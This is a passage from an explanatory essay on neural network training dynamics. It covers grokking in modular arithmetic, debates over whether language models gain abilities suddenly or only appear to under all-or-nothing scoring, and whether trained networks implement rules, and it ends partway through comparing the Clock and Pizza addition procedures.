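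The test loss in the division run rose for a long time and then fell, as in double descent. Power and colleagues suspect that this is a different phenomenon, because the loss fell long after the network had fitted its training data and because test accuracy never got worse.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a network has learned. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It began to generalise after around 10,000 passes through this training data. The researchers then used its weights and internal signals to work out how it was adding.

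The network places the numbers around a circle, adds their angles and picks the number whose angle is closest to the total. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 9 − 7 = 2. Seven numbers divide the circle into steps of 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, and 102.9° is two steps, the angle of 2. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and this total. The cosine is 1 when two angles coincide and smaller otherwise, so 2 gets the highest score.

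A single circle would be a rather fragile way to do this. Modulo 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network therefore uses several circles at once, each of which spaces the numbers differently. For a + b modulo P, the score of a possible answer c is approximately

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

where the sum runs over a few values of k, called frequencies, and the angles are in radians. (In the actual network, each term also has its own strength.) On the circle for k = 2, each number is two steps from the last instead of one, and so on. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

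| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A wrong answer that does fairly well on one circle does badly on another, which leaves the right answer far ahead.

The network has no separate step for adding angles. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and its middle layers combine these using an identity from school trigonometry:

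cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 5 and 4 this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. A matching identity gives the sine.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A formula with only these five terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. That fit might be a coincidence, so they also edited the scores directly. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the procedure.

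Nobody had put circles or trigonometry into the code or the data, and other networks solve the same problem differently. Quanta Magazine describes follow-up work at MIT that found a second method, which locates the answer from the line halfway between the two numbers' angles. Only about 40% of the procedures in the MIT team's networks were versions of these two methods, and the team could not decipher the rest. A designer could therefore know that a network would eventually learn modular addition without knowing which method it would use.

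### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to copies of the network from earlier in training and check how far the procedure had developed. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily inside a network before its visible performance jumps. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the network's scores. It falls as the circular procedure becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network can answer from memory, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circles. Training went through three phases:

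| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit for adding angles formed during the second phase, while the training loss and test loss changed little. The network suddenly generalised in the third phase, as it lost what it had memorised.

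A toy model in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why gradual changes inside a network can produce a sudden change in its answers. The model adds together the scores from a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. The generalising circuit favours the right answer to every question, while the memorising circuit favours the right answer to training questions but a wrong answer to new ones. If the memorising circuit weakens steadily from a strength of 10 to 0 while the generalising circuit grows from 0 to 10, the answers to new questions switch from wrong to right when the two strengths cross at 5, and the answers to training questions stay right throughout.

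The progress measures show steady progress in hindsight but are less useful for prediction. Nanda and colleagues could calculate them only after taking the finished network apart, which required a lot of manual work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive progress measures this way and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues also say that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

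### Why memorisation gives way

It is not obvious why a network that already fits its training examples should change at all. Varma and colleagues' answer depends on weight decay, a common form of regularization that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Training with weight decay minimises something like

loss = error on the training examples + ½α‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower the first term by making its right answers more confident, which normally takes larger weights. The second term makes large weights costly. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with a small weight norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the loss further by strengthening it and weakening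 the memorising one.

The generalising circuit must also be slower to learn, or there would be no delay. In the toy model, each circuit's strength is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight network that stalled when its weights started close to zero. Varma and colleagues slowed the generalising circuit by giving it a smaller starting weight, and the model grokked. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the training and test losses fell together. When the generalising circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, the test loss never fell. These conditions are enough to produce grokking in the toy model, but Varma and colleagues built the model to meet them, so it is little evidence of whether real networks meet them too.

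The theory's predictions about the amount of data are a better test of it. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a circuit that can add needs the same weight however many examples there are. If, to use invented numbers, memorising needs one unit of weight per example and adding needs 1,000 units in total, then memorising needs less weight below 1,000 examples and adding needs less above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size, and used it to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

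The first is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to add should go back to memorising, and lose its ability to handle new questions, if it continues to train on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks to add all pairs of numbers modulo 113 until the networks made no errors, then continued training on smaller subsets of those pairs. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero. As the theory also predicted, the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on that size. The networks lost a skill without seeing any new or contradictory examples, whereas the past-tense networks lost "went" because of training on other verbs.

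The second is semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network settles on a mixture, with middling test accuracy. It was harder to produce. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it, since training could also have settled on one circuit or the other. Ungrokking is therefore the more convincing result.

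Wrong answers in the training data may be a related case. Quanta Magazine reports that a University of Maryland team trained a network on data with random errors, and the network at first memorised them. After it grokked, it gave the correct answers even to questions whose training answers were wrong. Circuit efficiency would explain this if memorising each error requires extra weight, although the theory was not designed for this case.

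The theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, which the division run that made grokking famous did not use. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to favour efficient circuits.

### Explanations that don't need weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from a different observation. A network can sometimes fit its training data while its hidden units hardly change. In this lazy regime, the output is close to

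f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇f(w₀, x) for how much the output would change with each weight at the start. These rates of change act as fixed features of the input, and training only decides how much of each to use. In the rich regime, the hidden units themselves change and the network acquires new features. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training examples with the features it happened to start with, and only later learns features that work on new cases.

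The main example is a network that must learn the square of a weighted sum of its inputs. Its starting features are mostly suited to straight-line relationships. The network first uses these features to fit the training examples, which increases its test error, and then its hidden weights slowly line up with the weights in that sum. With D inputs, fixed features need on the order of D² examples to generalise, whereas learned features need only on the order of D. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constant factors. Grokking can occur when there are too few examples to generalise with the starting features but enough to generalise with learned ones.

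Kumar and colleagues could also lengthen or shorten the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training data, so the hidden units stay as they were for longer and generalisation comes later. A small enough constant removed the delay, both in their own example and in the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied. However, Kumar and colleagues give no precise formula for how much data or time a network needs to make the transition. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) lists work by Lyu and colleagues among the studies that support the same general account.

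Liu, Michaud and Tegmark offered an earlier explanation in *Omnigrok* (2022), based on the size of the weights. They argued that many settings with large weights fit the training data, but that test error is low only around a particular, smaller weight norm. A network that starts with large weights would quickly fit its training examples, but its weights would then take a long time to shrink to the size at which it generalises.

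A falling weight norm cannot be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. They argue that large starting weights matter because such weights make a network lazy. In support, they studied a network that grokked on pictures of handwritten digits because of its large starting weights. Rescaling the network's output, without changing those weights, removed the delay before generalisation.

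Circuit efficiency and the lazy-to-rich account are easier to reconcile. In both, the network first finds a solution that does not generalise, then more slowly finds one that does, and weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy regime. The importance of weight decay seems to vary, since Nanda and colleagues' transformers grokked only with some form of regularisation, while Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without it. The efficiency theory has passed the more surprising tests, but it covers fewer cases.

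### What sets the length of the delay?

Three papers from 2026 try to say how long a network will take to grok, or which choices matter most.

The most ambitious is a preprint by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They start from the fact that weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction in each update, apart from whatever the training examples do to it. The fraction is the learning rate η (the step size) multiplied by the strength of the decay λ. If memorising requires a large weight norm and generalising a smaller one, the delay is the time it takes to shrink from one to the other:

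T_grok − T_mem = Θ((1/γ) log(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²))

The left side is the number of updates between memorising and generalising, and the norms are those at memorisation and after grokking. The shrinkage rate γ is ηλ for plain gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW, the optimiser used in most of these experiments. Θ means the formula is right only up to constant factors. Halving the weight decay should roughly double the delay, but the ratio of the norms matters much less because it is inside a logarithm. The ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5 in the experiments, and by the formula, going from the lowest value to the highest lengthens the delay by only about two-thirds.

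Over 293 runs, the delay between memorisation and generalisation was inversely related to weight decay, with an R² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit), and to the learning rate, with an R² of 0.92. Its correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91. On a task where the norm was larger after generalisation than at memorisation, all 15 runs generalised without a delay, as the theory requires. At the moment of memorisation, the method predicted the remaining delay with an average error of 34.6% across 60 seeds, which is accurate enough to decide whether to leave a run going overnight but not to predict when it will finish.

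The proof is less secure than the fits. It treats the network as nearly linear in its weights, an approximation that nominally requires a width far above 2,000, but the networks in the experiments had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues argue that the approximation still works, since the norms shrank almost exactly as predicted. The law also applies only to training with regularization, so it does not cover Kumar and colleagues' networks, whose norms grew.

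Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, took a more empirical approach and trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations. They learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 updates, and the time they took roughly followed

T_grok ∝ H^−0.27 D^−2.04 η^−0.50 λ^−0.64

where H is the width of the network and D is the share of the table it trained on. Doubling the data makes generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only about 1.2 times faster. The formula has an R² of 0.73, or 0.82 with extra terms for how the factors interact. Each configuration had a single seed, but repeating ten of them with five seeds each gave a typical variation of only 8%. The paper carries a line from the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning,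 which is peer-reviewed, though the line is not independent confirmation that the conference accepted it.

The two formulas do not agree very well. Under the norm-separation law, doubling the weight decay should halve the delay, but in Kataria's fit it makes generalisation only about 1.6 times faster. Part of the difference may come from the type of network, or from Kataria counting from the start of training rather than from memorisation. Kataria also found that the weight norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would generalise, but how fast the norm fell did. This is consistent with the law, which depends on a ratio of norms rather than on the norm at memorisation alone.

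Kataria's formula also does not carry over to the older results. It implies that cutting the training share from 30% to 29% should lengthen the wait by about 7%, but Power and colleagues saw increases of 40 to 50% in that range on their task with rearrangements.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, another preprint, looked at depth, architecture and the activation function, which determines how a hidden unit responds to its input. The task was addition modulo 97, with 20% of the table for training. All five of their networks with four layers failed to generalise within 400,000 updates, while four of five with two layers succeeded, as did three of five with eight layers. But the eight-layer networks were also wider and had extra components to stabilise training. Four-layer networks could succeed too, if they were wider and had a higher learning rate and weaker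 weight decay:

| Activation function | Four-layer networks that generalised, first settings | Second settings |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

GELU looks like the worst choice under the first settings, but under the second it was the fastest and tied for the most successes. The effect of one choice therefore depends on the others, which makes general statements such as "deeper networks don't grok" unreliable.

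The same caution applies to comparing architectures. A transformer took an average of 50,800 updates to generalise after memorising, compared with 45,600 for an ordinary layered network. Manir and Rupa conclude that the difference between architectures largely disappears under matched conditions. But the two networks used different optimisers, learning rates and weight decay, so the comparison shows only that they can generalise about equally quickly when each has settings that suit it.

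Their results also show how much chance can affect the delay. The two-layer networks differed only in their random seed, but the delay was 20,000 updates in one run and 210,000 in another, and a fifth run never generalised in the time allowed. Kataria's 8% variation is far smaller. Timing may be fairly predictable under some settings and almost unpredictable under others, even on the same kind of arithmetic.

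### Does this happen outside modular arithmetic?

Evidence of grokking on more ordinary data is mixed. *Omnigrok* reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and the properties of molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and appeared in a slightly non-standard set-up. The digits network grokked because the researchers made its starting weights unusually large, which designers normally avoid.

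Some papers use the word "grokking" more loosely. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) relates grokking to the physics of avalanches, but the main experiment uses a task with only four possible inputs, all used for both training and testing. Wang acknowledges that this experiment shows an abrupt improvement rather than delayed generalisation, and leaves the standard case to a companion study.

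None of the experiments described here used a large language model. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that researchers had studied grokking only in extremely small networks, and Mikhail Belkin, who helped describe double descent, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks do today.

Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother curves in larger systems. A network can fit modular addition data in only two ways, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, probably through many circuits that develop at different speeds. Its total loss could then follow a smooth curve made up of many small jumps, as Kunin and colleagues suggest.

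## Do language models gain abilities suddenly, or does the measure make it look so?

Claims that language models gain abilities suddenly rest on two kinds of curve. One plots the scores of separate, fully trained models against their size, as in the work on inverse scaling. The other tracks a single network through training. A jump across sizes doesn't necessarily mean that any network learned abruptly, because the models on either side of it could each have learned gradually. Some famous jumps across sizes came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. The evidence for jumps within single training runs is better, and in several cases researchers have found the part of the network that changed.

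### Jumps from one size to the next

An emergent ability, as Wei, Tay and colleagues defined it in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a chart, performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it, so extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have revealed what was coming. They compiled dozens of examples from published tests, including these:

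| Task | Model family | Size at which performance rose |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion weights |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | Gopher | 280 billion |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion |

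Such results misled people at the time, as the last row illustrates. GPT-3 failed Word in Context even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM kept the same general design and succeeded at a larger scale.

The sizes in the table depend partly on how the models were trained. Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's weights and a similar amount of training computation, and Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the required sizes too. The charts also have few points. The jump on Word in Context lies between PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, and a gradual rise between those sizes would look the same as a sudden one.

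### Ten tokens, all of them right

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised the main objection, arguing that the models had improved smoothly and that all-or-nothing scoring had made the improvement look sudden.

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and only an exact match earns a point. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

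| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the third, accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth, but perfect answers become more than five times as common. A weaker model that gets each token right half the time would answer perfectly about once in 1,000 attempts. On a 100-question test, it would score zero about nine times out of ten and seem to lack the ability.

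To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows, following (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), and the chance of getting k tokens right is roughly

e^(−k(N/c)^α)

Nothing in this formula changes abruptly, but the longer the answer, the steeper the curve looks when size is on a logarithmic scale.

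Researchers tested whether the measure makes abilities look sudden. They had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many token changes, additions or deletions it would take to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. On these two tasks, the jump therefore came from the scoring and from tests too small to detect rare successes.

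Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. For example, successively larger models might give the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. If a model scores a point only when it gives the right answer the higher probability, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. When the probability passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed such jumps and scored the probabilities instead, and the jumps disappeared.

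"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported abilities. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled as emergent appeared under one of two measures, exact match or the multiple-choice score. This figure alone is less informative than it seems, because it depends partly on how often BIG-Bench uses those two measures. Some jumps would also appear by chance, because researchers could search through many combinations of task, measure and model family.

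Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell with model size even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because they could not use it to predict the model size at which a score would start to rise.

### Which jumps survive a smoother measure?

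Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the reported emergent abilities were artefacts, but they do not rule out that language models can have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

However, the harsh measure may be the relevant one. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a bank that uses a model for arithmetic gains little from one whose answers are usually close. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what it means to master a task. In the ten-token example, the model becomes much more useful between the first row and the third, but that does not imply that something abrupt happened inside it.

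Another reply is that some sudden changes remain under smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and gave 12 tests in English and Chinese to copies saved during training. Copies with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

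For the two exams, the researchers also tried two measures that do not depend on which option the model ranks first: the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option likewise stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, which is the best possible without using the question. The Brier score improved before the loss reached the 2.2 threshold, but was no better than 0.75 until then.

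The threshold on these exams therefore does not come from all-or-nothing scoring, though scores rise gradually past it rather than jumping. Du and colleagues also did not apply the smoother measures to the mathematics problems. Their threshold is a level of loss, not a model size. When all models train on the same amount of text, larger ones reach a lower loss, so it looks like a threshold in size, but a smaller model might cross it by training on more text. The value of 2.2 does not apply to other companies' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

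### How an induction head works

Comparing copies of a network saved during one training run avoids a weakness of comparisons across sizes, because all the copies come from the same network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have seen sharp changes within single runs in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal signals. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including ones based on word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which would be harder to blame on a single badly chosen measure.

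The best-known internal change involves attention heads. For each token, an attention head takes different amounts of information from that token and the ones before it, and these amounts are its attention pattern. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a text consists of the four tokens *atten*, *tion*, *needs*, *atten*, and the model must predict the next one.

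1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head passes information from each token to the one after it. The second position, *tion*, now carries a record that *atten* came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second *atten*, with these records. The best match is the second position.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of *tion*.

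The same steps work for a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training, so the head performs a simple form of in-context learning. If *blick* is followed by *wug* once in a text, the head makes *wug* a more likely prediction the next time *blick* appears.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Olsson and colleagues with showing in 2022 that language models contain induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports that when large transformers train on ordinary text, these heads appear at around the same time as a marked change in the loss. The timing suggests a connection, but it cannot show on its own that the heads cause the change.

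The mechanism suggests why progress might be abrupt. The induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head supplies its records, and those records don't help with this task until the induction head can use them. The network with two multiplied weights stalled for a similar reason, as each weight changed slowly while the other was small.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) examines how masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, acquire syntax. By Baherwani and colleagues' account of the study, BERT, a widely used model of this type, learned abruptly when particular attention heads picked up syntactic structure, such as the link between a verb and its object. The drop was in the loss, which is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring cannot have created it.

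### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

Changing a network's attention directly gives better evidence of cause. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia, a set of public language models with many saved copies from each training run. They studied ten runs, each with a different random seed, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, which tested copying, the prompt gave a string and then repeated it without its last token, which the model had to supply.

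At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to copy and others never did. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million weights, as did all ten at 410 million. Runs with different seeds succeeded at different times, but larger models succeeded earlier on average. In the run that the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. Two of the attention heads involved changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following clear patterns. One attended to the previous token, and the other attended to the token to copy.

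The researchers tested whether the network had been missing these patterns. They ran the prompt through the later copy, recorded its attention patterns, and made selected heads in the earlier copy use them, without changing the earlier copy's weights. Patching up to 16 heads in this way recovered most of the difference in performance, but no single head was enough. They found the same on three more tasks, including one in which the model must continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

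This shows that the earlier copy already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns. The two copies were usually only 1,000 updates apart in a run of 143,000, so the result does not show that patching could make an ability appear much earlier in training.

Plotting a probability can also make a steady change look abrupt. If the probability rises tenfold at each step, from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the first steps barely show on an ordinary chart. Yet the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, falls by the same amount each time. The changes in the attention patterns and the patching experiments are therefore more convincing than the shape of the probability curve.

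An artificial task helps explain the long wait. The network receives 16 binary digits, and each output digit must be 1 if three particular input digits contain an odd number of 1s. There are 560 ways to choose three digits out of 16. Finding two of the right three gives no advantage, because the third can still reverse the answer. The network therefore has little to guide it until it attends to all three. The loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped whenever the network learned the digits for another output. In the drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads had jointly found the right inputs. The network learned the outputs in different orders with different seeds.

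When the researchers added a bias towards the correct attention pattern, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Without that bias, doubling the number of input digits to 32 made every version of the task unlearnable within 10,000 updates, except those in which each output depended on only one input digit or on all of them. A more forgiving score would not remove this all-or-nothing pattern, because it comes from the task itself.

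In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small transformers while their loss was flat on tasks of this general kind. The networks often had a partial solution already, but their outputs were very repetitive, and their internal signals for different tokens became nearly parallel. So while its loss is flat, a network can have made some progress and still be temporarily failing to keep tokens distinct.

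Having more attention heads consistently helped in Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a network with more heads is more likely to find one soon. That would explain why larger language models gain abilities earlier and more reliably, but the Pythia experiments did not separate the effect of more heads from that of other differences in size. The language tasks were also simple, and all the models had fewer than a billion weights.

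### One size, two outcomes

When a run's success depends on its random seed, a chart with one model at each size may be misleading even if the measure is a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of learning a task rises from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90% over four sizes. The average over many runs would rise gradually. But if a developer trains only one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, and the developer would conclude that the ability emerged at the third size.

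Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern by training hundreds of small transformers. In one task, networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 random seeds at each size, the networks at many sizes formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that largely could not. On a related counting task, the performance curve across sizes was abrupt for some seeds and nearly straight for others, with the same data and all other settings unchanged.

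For addition, the most common result jumped at a certain network size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Success first became possible, quite abruptly, at three layers or, in the experiments on width, at two attention heads per layer. Networks had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so a developer who trains a single series of models can see the jump at a much larger size than the ability requires.

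The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with the highest loss on any token in the answer, so exact-match scoring did not create them. The highest loss is a continuous measure, but it still penalises a single bad mistake.

Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated separate runs with Qwen2.5, a family of public models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. There were 80 such versions for each mixture:

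| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results for the model with 0.5 billion weights |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most versions near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All versions around or above 25% |

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%. A model scores near zero only if it fails to produce a valid option, so the split mainly separated versions that had relearned the answer format from those that had not. It does not show a sudden gain in knowledge of history or law. The larger model (1.5 billion weights) consistently relearned the format at 10%. The clusters at that level also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, while the overall training loss formed a single smooth peak across the 80 versions.

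Variation between seeds might also account for some U-shaped curves across sizes. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as networks grew because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising. Nobody has checked whether this explains any of PaLM's results, which came from one model at each size.

### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

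A language model's total loss usually falls smoothly, but Kunin and colleagues suggested that a smooth curve may consist of many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues proposed an earlier version of this idea, the quantization model, in 2023. According to Baherwani and colleagues' summary of the model, a network learns each of many separate skills, called quanta, abruptly, and the loss averages over all of them.

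Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at scattered times, and each skill lowers the total loss by 0.002. The loss falls by 2 altogether, in steps too small to notice. A test that depends on one of those skills would still show a jump, because it measures only that skill.

Some tasks may need several skills together. If a task needs five, and a model has each with an independent probability of 0.5, it has all five only 3% of the time. At 0.8 this rises to 33%, and at 0.95 to 77%. The same calculation applies to the ten-token answer, but there a model that gets nine tokens right has produced most of the answer, and a fairer score can give it credit. If a model with four of the five skills does no better than a model with none, there is no partial success to credit, and the steep rise reflects what the network can do. Schaeffer and colleagues find this hypothesis interesting and accept that some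 abilities might really appear abruptly, though they consider it an open question whether quanta are the cause.

The evidence so far partly supports the model. Michaud and colleagues had identified continuing a numbered list as one quantum in Pythia, and Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that the models learned it abruptly. But the boundaries of a skill are less clear than the word "quantum" implies. When Baherwani and colleagues tested copying on several strings, the same network began to copy them correctly at different times, though it used many of the same attention heads. They suspect that one part of a network learns how to copy while others learn when to copy. An average over many strings would then rise more gradually than the result for any one string, so even a real change inside the network can look abrupt or smooth depending on how many examples the test includes.

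## Does a trained network follow a rule or a collection of heuristics?

The past-tense network of 1986 often added "ed" to verbs it had not been trained on, although nobody had programmed that rule into it. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule may be no more than a description of the language. In their view, "add ed" summarises much of what the network does but does not correspond to any part of it.

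Pinker and Prince agreed that nobody could easily point to a rule among the network's units and weights, but they didn't think this settled the matter. Nobody could point to one in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems either, yet the computer follows its program exactly. They distinguished three ways in which networks might relate to rules:

- **Implementing rules.** The network carries out the steps of a rule as a chip carries out a program, and the rule describes exactly what it does.
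- **Replacing rules.** Nothing in the network matches the steps of a rule. The rule is a rough summary, and the network may depart from it in some cases. Pinker and Prince took this to be Rumelhart and McClelland's position.
- **Forcing new rules.** The network has distinct parts with recognisable meanings, and these predict its behaviour, but they are not the parts that anyone would have proposed from studying the task alone.

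Pinker and Prince were writing about explanations of the human mind, but their distinctions suggest how to examine any network. If a network implements a rule, its intermediate states should match the rule's steps, and damage to one part should disable one step. Researchers can now check both predictions in trained networks.

### Several procedures for the same sum

Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition, which adds angles on a circle, comes close to implementing a rule. The researchers could write the procedure down, and removing its parts had the effects they expected. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always learn this procedure, which they call the Clock. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and analyzed two of them. One, a standard transformer, used the Clock. The other, whose attention always weighted both numbers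 equally, used a procedure they call the Pizza, which Quanta Magazine described as working from the line halfway between two angles.

The Pizza also places the numbers around a circle, but then finds the point midway between the two numbers to be added. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add to 4 modulo 12. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on.

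This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, have different sums, but both midpoints fall at the centre, where all the lines cross. The two procedures therefore score a possible answer c differently:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

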